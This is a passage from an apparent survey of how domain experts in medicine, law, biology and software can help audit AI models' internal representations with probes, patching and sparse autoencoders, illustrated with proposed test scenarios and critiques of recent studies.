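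An oracle also gives no reliable sign of when its answer is a guess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that researchers who tried released oracles on safety tasks found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check. For now, an oracle's answer is best treated as a suggestion to test with a probe and a patch.

### The heart-attack example

The way these tests are run can change their conclusions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. The paper proposes an online platform where researchers would post replications, failures and criticisms, develop guidelines from them, and trace each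 claim back to its evidence.

They illustrate such a check with an imagined hospital model that reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. A study has used patching to identify the components that supposedly do the reasoning. The auditors get the same model, code and data. They confirm that the altered descriptions read naturally and make the model less accurate, then reproduce the main results on new cases. These checks succeed, but the auditors then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they recalculate with the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the important components have almost no effect, or the opposite effect.

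In a hypothetical example, a model assigns 20% probability to "urgent", 20% to "non-urgent" and 60% to other words before a patch, and 35%, 40% and 25% after it. The probability of "urgent" has nearly doubled, but "non-urgent", which was equally likely before the patch, is now slightly more likely. The patch has made the model more likely to answer with one of the two labels, but not more likely to choose "urgent" over "non-urgent".

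The auditors reject the claim until somebody repeats the study with a measure chosen in advance. The example gives a strong reason to set both the measure and the pass mark beforehand, since an exact replication would have reproduced the mistake. None of its nine steps requires a clinician, but an expert-built audit would need one to confirm that the altered descriptions no longer suggest a heart attack, which is hard to judge because some patients have unusual symptoms.

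### Grading the methods

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes grading interpretation methods in five tiers. A method should be accurate and relevant to its task, survive review by experts, give stable results that different people understand in the same way, work on many kinds of data, and lead to predictions that new experiments confirm. For the expert review, the paper recommends hiding from reviewers which results came from the method and mixing in negative controls, which are results that ought to look wrong.

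Sanchez and Yu's main example is a method that searches for combinations of genes linked to a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Cardiovascular biologists reviewed its suggestions mixed with middle-ranked and random combinations, without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of its five leading suggestions. This is impressive, but the method uses decision trees, which are much easier to read than a language model. Its high marks are also unsurprising, because Yu helped develop it and it inspired the grading scheme. The one method in the comparison that examines a language model's internal components got partial marks on four tiers and none on the fifth. It had identified components that helped a model grade prostate cancer from pathology reports, but Sanchez and Yu found it unclear how those components related to a urologist's reasoning.

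The blinded review would be easy to adapt. An auditor could collect the ten notes that most strongly activate her signal, do the same for several random features, and ask doctors what the notes in each set have in common. If they mention immobility as often for the random sets as for hers, she has little reason to trust her label for the signal. Tian and colleagues used a similar check on their generated texts, and raters judged all 16 deliberately mismatched texts to be unrelated or only weakly related.

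### Who can run these tests

Patching and ablation require access to both read and change a model's activations, but companies that sell access to their models usually return only text. The developer's staff and outsiders to whom it grants the necessary access can run the full procedure on a commercial model, but a hospital or law firm that only pays to use the model cannot.

Most published studies in specialized fields therefore use small open models. The two that Basu and colleagues tested have about 7 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and the largest in Jiang's study has 410 million. Models of this size are affordable to study, but the verdict applies only to the model tested. A smaller model might rely on the word "flight", while a larger one might have learned that a plaster cast and a long flight carry the same danger, or might have learned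 a subtler shortcut that the smaller model doesn't use.

An auditor without access to the model's internals can give it all 160 test notes and record its answers. If it recommends considering a clot whenever a patient has flown, she has found the shortcut. If it answers every note correctly, she has good evidence that the wording of these notes doesn't mislead it, but she can't check whether the same internal signal produces its answers about flights, plaster casts and coach journeys.

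## Law: testing for legally significant facts

An auditor working on law may be able to skip some interviews, because researchers have already written down many of the distinctions lawyers draw in trade secret disputes. A trade secret is information, such as a recipe or manufacturing method, that is valuable because competitors don't know it. In the United States, a company can sue a competitor for obtaining its secret improperly, but only if the company took reasonable steps to protect it.

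### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't specify which steps are reasonable. A trade-secret lawyer knows that a signed nondisclosure agreement helps the company that sues (the plaintiff), and that keeping the recipe on an unprotected shared drive helps the competitor being sued (the defendant).

She can also judge how similar an earlier decision, or precedent, is to her own case in the ways that matter legally. A dispute over a pump design may be more like one over a cake recipe, if both owners showed the secret to visitors, than like another pump dispute in which the owner locked the drawings away. If a precedent hurts her client, she may try to distinguish it, which means arguing that it doesn't apply because its facts differ in a way that matters. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that language models had particular trouble assessing citations to cases that a court had distinguished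 or criticized, although its four test sets had only 17 to 37 citations each.

Lawyers also know how courts apply vague words. Chinese law usually punishes theft in a dwelling more severely than ordinary theft, and lawyers read past cases to decide whether a dormitory, a tent or a motorhome counts as a dwelling. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (Luo, Huang et al., 2025) used language models to collect Chinese judgments that discussed such terms in detail. The term applied in more than ten cases for every one in which it didn't, perhaps because prosecutors take only strong cases to court. A model could therefore be right on over 90% of cases like these by always answering that the term applies.

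### HYPO and CATO

Kevin Ashley's program HYPO, the subject of his 1991 book, described trade-secret cases by their dimensions. A dimension is a range of values that increasingly favours one side. For example, the more outsiders a plaintiff has told about its secret, the stronger the defendant's case. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) points out that 10 of HYPO's 13 dimensions were yes-or-no facts.

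Vincent Aleven's CATO (1997), a program for teaching legal argument, replaced dimensions with 26 factors. Each factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side, and each side has 13. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), the factors draw largely on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) gives the reason for each factor, including these four.

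| Factor | Side it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff revealed the information while negotiating with the defendant | Defendant | The plaintiff gave its property away |
| The defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to switch jobs and bring the information | Plaintiff | The defendant used improper means |
| The defendant was an employee who developed the plaintiff's product alone | Defendant | The defendant should have property rights in his own invention |
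| The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff | The plaintiff took reasonable steps to protect its property |

MYCIN's rules left out reasons like these. An auditor can use these reasons to work out which changes to a case should matter. But a yes-or-no factor doesn't capture differences of degree, so she may still need to ask a lawyer whether telling two outsiders is as damaging as telling two hundred.

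### Reading the factors from three models

*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) tested whether the activations of three small open language models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, contain information about all 26 factors.

Real cases usually involve several factors at once, so the researchers had a language model write passages of two to four sentences, each built around one factor. A second model labelled every passage and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any. In a blind check of 220 passages, human labels matched the models' on 217.

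The researchers used about half the passages for training and the rest for testing. At each of three layers, they averaged a model's activations over each passage and trained a linear probe for each factor to tell passages with that factor from the others. At the best layer, the probes' AUCs were between 0.998 and 1.000 for every factor in every model.

They then tried to detect each factor from only one or five SAE features, which they chose using the training passages. The table gives the average AUC over the 26 factors at each model's middle layer.

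| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

A few features carry most of the information that the probes used. The factor that a single feature detected least well was the defendant's use of restricted materials, with an AUC of 0.861 in Qwen3-1.7B. Using five features raised the AUC to 0.970.

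A text baseline that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words also had a nearly perfect AUC, so the probes' scores aren't strong evidence that the models have learned the lawyers' distinctions. The probes could have succeeded by detecting phrases such as "no access controls", without any representation of the legal idea. The comparison with random features doesn't rule this out, because one well-chosen word would also beat five random words.

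The study shows that information about every factor can be read from the activations, and it gives auditors 78 features to test, one for each factor in each model. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that their result doesn't separate a factor from the wording that expresses it. They also didn't change any activations, so the study can't show whether a model's answers depend on the features.

### Could be reverse-engineered, or was

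Two of the factors that favour the defendant would make a good audit. One applies if a competitor could discover the information by reverse engineering, such as by taking the product apart, and the other applies if the defendant actually did so. In US law, taking apart a product bought in a shop is a proper way to learn its secrets. If the defendant could have done this but copied stolen drawings instead, it can argue that the information was too easy to discover to count as a secret, but it may still lose.

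In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single feature was the same for both factors, with AUCs of 0.958 and 0.951. The feature may respond to reverse engineering as a topic. The AUC for actual reverse engineering is too coarse to show this, because only about 3.5% of the negative passages were about possible reverse engineering. A feature that couldn't tell the two factors apart but was otherwise perfect would still have an AUC of about 0.98. The full probe's AUC was at least 0.998, so it did separate them, though perhaps by relying on words like "could".

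Zhang and Ashley suggest testing passages that vary the legal facts instead of the wording. In one possible test, only the middle sentence of the passage changes. Each passage begins, "Arden sells a pump and keeps the spacing of its valves secret," and ends, "Calder, a competitor, later received Arden's drawings from a former Arden employee and now sells a pump with the same spacing."

| Middle sentence | Signal for "could be" | Signal for "was" | Signal for the phrase |
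|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured:** Calder had already bought an Arden pump, taken it apart and measured the spacing. | High | High | Low |
| **Hobbyist:** A hobbyist had already reverse-engineered an Arden pump and measured the spacing, but told nobody. | High | Low | High |
| **Failed:** Calder had already tried to reverse-engineer an Arden pump, but the valves crumble when anyone opens it, so nobody can measure the spacing. | Low | Low | High |
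| **Unopened:** Anyone who opened an Arden pump could measure the spacing with a ruler, but nobody had. | High | Low | Low |

A signal for the general topic would be high in all four. As with the flight notes, the auditor would need many such sets, with the phrase "reverse-engineered" moved to different passages. A lawyer would need to check them. The lawyer might object, for instance, that Calder could have learned the spacing from the hobbyist, so that passage says the hobbyist told nobody.

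For the patching test, the auditor asks the model, for each passage, whether Calder first learned the spacing by proper means and whether a competitor could have learned it from the pump. She then copies the "was" signal from the measured passage into the hobbyist passage. If the model uses that signal as a lawyer would, its answer about Calder should move from no towards yes, while its answer about competitors should stay at yes. When she copies the "could be" signal from the unopened passage into the failed one, the answer about competitors should move towards yes, while the answer about Calder should stay at no. If copying the shared feature in Qwen3-1.7B moves both answers, that feature does not separate the two facts.

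### Changing a model's verdict

The closest published experiment to this patching test concerns Chinese criminal law. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 charges. In each pair, the facts of one case establish the charge, and the other case changes one decisive condition so that the charge is no longer established. Language models helped write the altered cases, and criminal-law annotators inspected a sample. The models tested often gave a guilty verdict for both cases in a pair.

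The researchers took pairs of cases that a model had decided correctly and averaged the difference in activations between the two cases in each pair. They then added this difference to the model's activations on cases where it had wrongly found the defendant guilty. In Qwen3-8B, this pushed the model towards the correct verdict, most clearly near layer 22. Reversing the change generally had the opposite effect, and random changes had less effect. When the researchers fitted the change to each case and adjusted its strength, they could correct 71% to 83% of the wrong verdicts, depending on which type of legal condition had changed.

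However, the same changes weakened the correct guilty verdicts in the matching cases. The direction may therefore have carried a general lean towards acquittal as well as information about the missing condition. The pump test has the same problem, since both reverse-engineering factors favour the defendant. The auditor should also test the model on an unrelated question, such as whether Arden protected its drawings. If patching makes a "no" answer more likely, the patch probably carries a general lean towards defendants.

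Wang and colleagues also found that training on paired cases can teach a model very little about the law. After ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs, the models scored about 99% on new pairs but only about 50% on cases from other collections. Half of those cases lacked enough evidence for the charge, and the models found the charge established in at least 94% of them. This is another reason to keep audit scenarios private.

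A model's written reasons cannot replace these tests. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the law that seven open models had to apply, for example from the right to private life to the ban on torture. The models usually named the right legal authority, as the prompt told them to, but their verdicts changed much less consistently. Some verdicts should stay the same, because facts can violate both rights or neither, so the clearest evidence comes from 12 contract questions in which the correct answer did change. Six models changed their verdicts on these questions only 50 to 67% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues also read the models' developing verdicts from their activations, but they suggest patching only as future work.

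### Neurons for legal questions

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched seven open models for neurons (individual units in a layer) that the models depend on to answer legal questions. They used multiple-choice questions about law from China, the United States and Switzerland. For comparison, they also tested the models on mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation.

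For each task, the researchers scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by how strongly a small change in that activation would affect the probability of the correct answer. They then set the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons to zero, and accuracy on that task usually fell almost to zero. Suppressing the same number of random neurons typically lowered accuracy much less, but not always. In Gemma 3 12B, suppressing random neurons cut the score on Swiss law from 39.8% to 7.4% and raised the score on Chinese law from 28.5% to 51.6%.

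Scores near zero are suspicious in a multiple-choice test. The American questions have five options, so a model with no legal knowledge could still get about 20% by guessing. Qwen3-8B got 0.2%. Suppressing the neurons probably stopped it from answering in the expected format, so the score is weak evidence about its legal reasoning. Even without any suppression, one Gemma model scored 0.76% on a two-option common-sense test.

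After Onami and colleagues excluded neurons that mattered for all seven tasks, suppressing the neurons identified for one task mainly affected that task. Neurons for the three legal tests also overlapped relatively often, and Onami and colleagues take this as a sign of legal components that span jurisdictions. But in several models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and common sense. Those tests were multiple-choice too, so some of the overlap may come from the format. An auditor could check this by asking legal and non-legal questions in exactly the same format. Even then, finding neurons that a model needs to answer legal questions wouldn't show whether it distinguishes what Calder did from what Calder could have done.

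### Overruled precedents

A lawyer who relies on a precedent must check that no later court has overruled it (declared that courts should no longer follow it). Legal database publishers employ editors to track overrulings, as *Validate Your Authority* (2026) describes.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They gave each model the full overruling opinion and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case in 73% of the pairs and GPT-5 in 71%. GPT-5's accuracy was 82% for opinions since 1954 but 35% for those before 1882, a group of only 17.

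The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and Gemini 42%, mostly because Gemini often answered "unknown". When asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models scored 100%. This is weak evidence of legal understanding, because the correct answer was always "false" and a model could get it by comparing the dates. These models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better on all three questions.

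An audit could test whether a model tracks a court's power to overrule a decision, which dates don't reveal. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) points out that overruling depends on whether the later court has power over the earlier one. Suppose an opinion says that a Texas appeals court decision was wrong and that courts should not follow it. The decision no longer binds Texas courts if the opinion comes from the Texas Supreme Court, but it still binds them if the opinion comes from an Ohio court. The auditor can change only the court and keep the opinion's wording and date. A signal that tracks whether the decision still binds should then change, while one that tracks critical language should not.

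### Other places and other dates

This test suits common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, where precedents can bind later courts. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) explains that civil-law systems rely mainly on legal codes and give precedents less weight. Law also differs within a country. Many US states protect information as a trade secret only if competitors can't readily discover it by proper means, but California's definition omits this requirement. Calder may therefore get less help in California from the fact that anyone could have measured the pump.

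An auditor should state the jurisdiction in every scenario, because the model may otherwise guess it from the language of the question, as *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found, and reason well about the wrong country's law. *CrossLex* (2026) could supply contrasts, because it covers the same issues under the laws of China, California and Germany and includes wrong answers that swap one place's rule for another's. Before using these, the auditor should check that the model can reproduce both rules. *Place Matters* (2025) found that leading models invented legal facts at different rates for different places, so a wrong answer may reflect missing information about local law instead of a shortcut.

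Changes in the law provide especially clean tests because the auditor may need to alter only a date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German police officer who suspects a motorist of drunk driving in March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. This was unlawful at the time but would have been lawful from 24 August 2017, when a change in the law took effect. Legal experts accepted only 312 of the 697 questions that language models drafted for the study. Some of the rejected questions had the same answer under both versions of the law, so they would have been useless for an audit.

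*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil cases decided between 2022 and 2024, after China's Civil Code took effect in 2021. Which law applies generally depends on when the events happened, and the courts applied the new code in half of the cases and earlier laws in the other half. Each model was scored on how well the legal provisions it chose, and the version of each, matched the court's. Every model scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Most errors involved applying the new code to old events.

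The models had the relevant knowledge. They identified which version of the law a provision came from at least 88% of the time and correctly answered over 80% of questions about when each version applies. A hint to consider when events happened and whether the new law applied retroactively raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 0.02 to 0.11.

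Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the models' answers depended on an internal signal for the date. An auditor could run the blood-sample case with dates in March and September 2017, then copy the activations that distinguish the dates from one run into the other. If a probe can detect which version of the law applies but copying that signal doesn't change the answer, the model may be defaulting to the current law even though it has the information to choose the right version.

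## Biology: testing for causes and not only associations

An auditor in biology may encounter two kinds of model. One is a language model that discusses biology, for example by interpreting a laboratory's results. The other learns directly from data about genes, proteins or cells rather than from text. Geneformer, a model of the second kind, was trained on about 30 million cells, each represented as a list of genes ranked by how active they are.

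A biologist can help audit a language model much as a lawyer can, by judging written cases and explaining which fact determined their judgment. Geneformer has no written cases, and its features respond to patterns of gene activity, so the biologist has to work out what a feature detects from a list of genes.

In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) made such lists for two other models of cells, scGPT and scVI. For each SAE feature, they took the ten cells that activated it most and found similar cells that didn't activate it at all. They then replaced the activity of one gene at a time with its activity in the similar cell and recorded which replacements weakened the feature. In a blinded test, an immunologist examined the most influential genes for 20 random features and 20 ordinary neurons from each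 model. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons, and one was labeled "cytotoxic lymphocyte", a cell that kills infected cells. But for nearly half of the features, neither the immunologist nor an automatic database search found an interpretation. The study used only one expert, so it can't show whether a second would have chosen the same labels.

### What a biologist notices

Some of the knowledge this work requires is tacit. Suppose a feature responds to genes from mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. A database might label the feature "energy production", but a biologist who has handled such data may suspect damaged cells. Researchers measure gene activity by counting RNA molecules, and a torn cell loses much of its RNA but keeps the RNA inside its mitochondria. The feature may therefore detect an artefact of how the laboratory handled the cells.

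Experience also helps a biologist notice a missing control. If one gene becomes less active after researchers silence another, she will ask what happened in cells given the same treatment with no gene targeted, because the treatment itself can stress a cell.

She also knows that genes often become more active together without one controlling the other. The genes for ribosomes, which build proteins, all become more active when a cell grows quickly, but they don't switch one another on. Transcription factors are proteins that do control genes. To find out which genes a factor controls, researchers can silence it and see which genes change in activity.

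### Geneformer and scGPT

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether models of cells represent this kind of control or only which genes rise together. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on 2,000 leukaemia cells and saved its activations for about 2,000 genes per cell at all 18 layers. An SAE for each layer broke these activations down into 4,608 features, at most 32 of which could be active for any one gene. Kendiukhov trained the SAEs for scGPT's 12 layers on activations from 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells. The SAEs produced 82,525 working features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

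To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes for which it was most active and searched for a match in five databases, which cover biological processes, protein interactions, and the known targets of transcription factors. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one entry. One Geneformer feature, for example, responded most strongly to genes used in cell division.

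Kendiukhov then ablated 50 well-labelled features at Geneformer's layer 11, one at a time. For the median feature, ablation affected the genes covered by its label 2.36 times as much as other genes. Some of this difference may come from the design of the test, because the labels were based on the genes for which each feature was most active, and zeroing a feature has no direct effect where it was already zero. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, so ablation affected labelled genes about as much as others. Kendiukhov hadn't kept the cells' original activity levels for that test and gave every gene the same value, which probably weakened the effect.

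The most important test used data from experiments in which another team had silenced genes in the same type of leukaemia cell. Kendiukhov chose 100 silenced genes, gave Geneformer 20 cells for each, and compared its features with those for control cells, which had received the same treatment aimed at no gene. Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the genes. Of the 100 genes, 48 were transcription factors with known targets. If Geneformer represents what a factor controls, silencing the factor should change features linked to its targets. This happened for only 3 of the 48, or about 6% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 17%), while the study's criterion for success was at least 30%.

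Geneformer's SAEs were trained only on leukaemia cells, which might have limited what they could find, so Kendiukhov trained new ones on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. This time 5 of the 48 factors passed, but none was among the original three. If the SAEs were detecting real knowledge about particular factors, some of the original three should probably have passed again.

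Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer and not in the SAEs. That is plausible, but a biologist would want a positive control to check that the known targets changed in the silenced cells themselves. A factor may control a gene in the liver but not in a leukaemia cell. If the target didn't change, a good model would not have responded, and the test would have counted this as a failure. The database of targets is also incomplete, and the silencing test did not include scGPT.

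### Why the labels looked better than the experiment

Geneformer would have looked much better in an audit that used only the database labels. More than half of its features had a label, and 2,222 of the matches were with the known targets of a transcription factor. These matches do not by themselves show that the model has learned how genes are controlled, because a factor's targets tend to rise and fall together, and a feature that detects only this pattern will receive the same label. The study exceeded three of its five criteria for success, partly met a fourth, and failed the only one that used the silencing experiments.

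Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, had already found a similar problem with attention, which determines how much a model draws on one gene while processing another. Some researchers have treated attention as a map of which genes control which. Geneformer's attention predicted which genes would respond when researchers silenced another gene (AUC 0.704) about as well as the correlation between genes' activity did (0.703). Ranking genes by how much their activity varied from cell to cell predicted this better (0.881), although that ranking does not depend on which gene was silenced.

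That ranking, like a text baseline, shows how well a predictor can do without any information about control. Even in a second cell type, where attention beat correlation by 0.747 to 0.658, the ranking by variability scored higher than both, at 0.866.

### Tracing links between features

In a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated features in both models and recorded which features in later layers changed. When an ablated feature and a feature that changed in response both had database labels, they shared at least one label about 53% of the time. Some of these effects resembled textbook biology. For example, ablating features for DNA damage changed features for cell division, and cells stop dividing when their DNA is damaged.

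The links did much worse as predictions about real genes. They correctly predicted whether silencing one gene would raise or lower another 56.4% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. Of 599 silenced genes, 36 had significantly more of their predicted targets among the genes that responded. The study used a 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so chance alone would produce about 30.

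Kendiukhov also overinterprets some of the links. The method measured effects only in later layers, so every link had to run from an earlier layer to a later one. Kendiukhov nevertheless treats this direction in all 300 links from DNA repair to cell division as evidence that the model has learned the biological order of events. In scGPT, some of the features with the widest effects had labels for mitochondrial energy production. A biologist would first check whether damaged cells explain this, but Kendiukhov infers that the model is organised around energy.

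Kendiukhov is the sole author of all three studies, which examine the same two models and rely heavily on the same silencing experiments, so they do not independently confirm one another. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) provides some outside support by citing a separate study in which models of this kind did not outperform simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene. Kendiukhov has released the code and the trained SAEs, so another laboratory could repeat the work and add the missing positive control.

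### Turning labels into predictions

A label is more informative if it implies a prediction that could be false. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied this idea to a model that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. They showed a language model four stretches of protein that activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. It did so at least half the time for 17 of 141 features. Separately, the language model described each feature in a sentence, which the researchers turned into a prediction.

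If a feature responds to amino acids that hold a zinc atom in place, it should be active more often at known zinc-binding sites. These amino acids are usually histidine and cysteine, so a feature that responds to any histidine would also be more active at those sites. Jedryszek and Crook avoided this problem by comparing zinc-binding histidines with other histidines, and zinc-binding cysteines with other cysteines. All 17 feature descriptions named the right amino acids, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about the surroundings or function of those amino acids held up.

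Their odd-one-out test also had a shortcut, since a rule based only on which amino acids were present chose correctly 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than the language model (34.3%). The researchers also changed nothing inside Boltz-1, so they can't say whether it uses these features to predict a protein's shape. *GENOME-FACTORY* (2026), a software library for models trained on DNA, has the same limitation. It links features to measurements such as sequence length, and its developers call this an initial step, not a validated tool for discovery.

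For language models, an SAE trained on specialist text may give an auditor better features to examine. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models from about 195,000 medical questions. These SAEs accounted for roughly 15 to 20% more of the variation in the activations than general-purpose ones. Their features included infectious mononucleosis and injuries to the thigh bone, while examples from a general SAE included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

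About 94% of those questions came from one collection of medical entrance exams, so the features may suit exam questions better than patients' notes. An auditor could check this by testing the labels on other medical text, as *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) does for SAEs trained on a medical search system. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a label predicted when a feature would be active. This test doesn't show that Gemma uses the feature to reach a diagnosis.

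### Few tests of biological reasoning

Few studies have examined the internals of language models on biological questions, and most of those concern recall. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two models based on Meta's Llama which of two compounds belonged to a group of drugs, such as those that narrow blood vessels. They then changed the group so that the other compound was correct. Copying early activations from the words that named the original group moved the models most of the way back to the original answer. This is expected because early activations still largely reflect the words.

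Their probes also separated drug groups with opposite effects almost perfectly, even before the first layer had processed the text. A text baseline would probably have done the same, because "agonists" and "antagonists" are different words.

Khwaja and colleagues describe biomedical interpretability as underexplored. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one other recent project, in which Marinescu and colleagues used patching to map where medical models store specialist concepts. The triage study by Basu and colleagues comes closer to testing a judgement, but the judgement is about medical urgency. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) finds that models trained on DNA fail to learn how the position of a regulatory sequence affects a gene, and notes that nobody has systematically probed them for such knowledge. None of these studies tests whether a language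 model can tell evidence that one gene controls another from evidence that the activity of two genes rises together.

### Two genes that change together

An auditor could test this with notes about two fruit fly genes, *alder* and *birch*, whose names are invented so that the model can't answer from memory. The first four notes begin, "In 200 flies, alder and birch rose and fell together." The fifth begins, "In 200 flies, alder and birch rose and fell independently." After each note, the auditor asks whether the evidence shows that *alder* increases the activity of *birch*. A dummy treatment is the silencing procedure aimed at no gene.

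| Version | Rest of the note | Correct answer | Signal for rising together | Signal for *alder*'s influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forward** | Silencing alder halved the activity of birch. Silencing birch did not affect alder, and a dummy treatment affected neither. | Yes | High | High |
| **Reverse** | Silencing birch halved the activity of alder. Silencing alder did not affect birch, and a dummy treatment affected neither. | No | High | Low |
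| **Artefact** | Silencing alder halved the activity of birch, and so did a dummy treatment. Silencing birch did not affect alder. | No | High | Low |
| **Untested** | A dummy treatment affected neither, and nobody has silenced alder or birch. | No | High | Low |
| **Independent** | The same as in the forward version | Yes | Low | High |

The forward and reverse notes contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words can't tell them apart. The independent note is realistic because a cell can chemically activate a transcription factor without making more of it, so the factor's activity may not track the amount of RNA from its gene.

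A biologist should check the notes before anyone uses them. She might object that silencing *alder* could make the flies ill, and that *birch* might then fall along with hundreds of other genes. The auditor could fix this by adding that other genes hardly changed. She might also say that *alder* could act through a third gene, which is why the question is about influence and not direct control.

In the patching test, the auditor copies the signal for *alder*'s influence from the forward note into the reverse one. If the model uses the signal as a biologist would, its answer should move towards yes. Its answer to a second question, whether the two genes rose and fell together, should remain yes.

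Geneformer can't take these notes as input, but an auditor could build a similar contrast from cell data. She would need pairs of genes with equally strong positive correlations in activity, where silencing experiments show that the first gene controls the second in some pairs but not in others. She could then lower the first gene's activity in the model's input and check whether the model's output for the second gene changes more in the pairs where the first gene controls the second.

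### Expert, database and experiment

Audits in biology can draw on three kinds of reference, each of which supplies something the others lack.

| Reference | What it contributes | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Other explanations to rule out, missing controls, and signs of an artefact | Whether one gene controls another in a particular cell |
| Database | Quick labels for thousands of features, based on known biology | Whether a feature reflects control or only genes that rise together |
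| Experiment | What changes when researchers silence a gene | Whether the effect is direct, or would occur in another type of cell |

An experiment can correct both the expert and the database, which is useful now that some models outscore biologists on written tests. But these references can also conflict. Suppose a database lists a gene as a factor's target, but silencing the factor in leukaemia cells doesn't change the gene's expression. The entry may come from work on liver cells, a second factor may have compensated, or the silencing may have been too weak. A biologist can suggest how to tell these explanations apart, but the auditor should leave that pair of genes out of the model's score until someone has done so.

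## Software: testing for what code does and not how it looks

Software should be the easiest of the three fields to audit, because anyone can run a program. A programmer can try a function on a thousand inputs in seconds, whereas a lawyer can only predict what a court would decide and a biologist may wait weeks for an experiment. Researchers can therefore label thousands of programs correct or incorrect without asking an expert about each one.

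Those labels are only as reliable as the tests they are based on. A function that emails customers their invoices can pass every test its programmers wrote if those tests only request the customer's own invoices, yet still send her anyone else's invoice if she asks for it. Writing better tests requires someone who knows what the program is for, who might attack it, and why its designers built it as they did.

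### What programmers know beyond the code

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory, and that the code and documents are secondary. In his main example, one group of programmers had written a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend it and received the annotated code, the design documents and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, the second group proposed additions that made no use of facilities the documents discussed at length. Members of the first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible,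 but later additions had made that structure useless.

According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory can explain what each part of a program corresponds to in the world, justify its design, and see how best to fit in a change. He believed nobody could reduce this knowledge to rules, because it depends on recognising similarities, as people do with faces and tunes. Two cases from his and his contacts' experience can't establish such a strong claim. But an audit only needs experts to judge a particular piece of code, and the first group did that easily.

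Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 real code reviews. The reviewers typically began by finding out what a change was for, then compared it with the solution they had expected and with an ideal one. The study didn't measure how many faults they caught, but it suggests a useful interview question. Before showing a reviewer the invoice function, an auditor can ask what she expects to find in it. She might say it should compare the invoice's owner with the logged-in user before doing anything else. A missing check is hard to notice without that expectation, because there is no faulty line to see.

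### 576 ways to look for correctness

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested how reliably a model's activations indicate whether a program is correct. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and CodeLlama. For each programming task, they paired a correct solution with a language model's failed attempt, then used the differences in activations to find a direction for correctness. They tested this direction by using it to pick the one correct program out of four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

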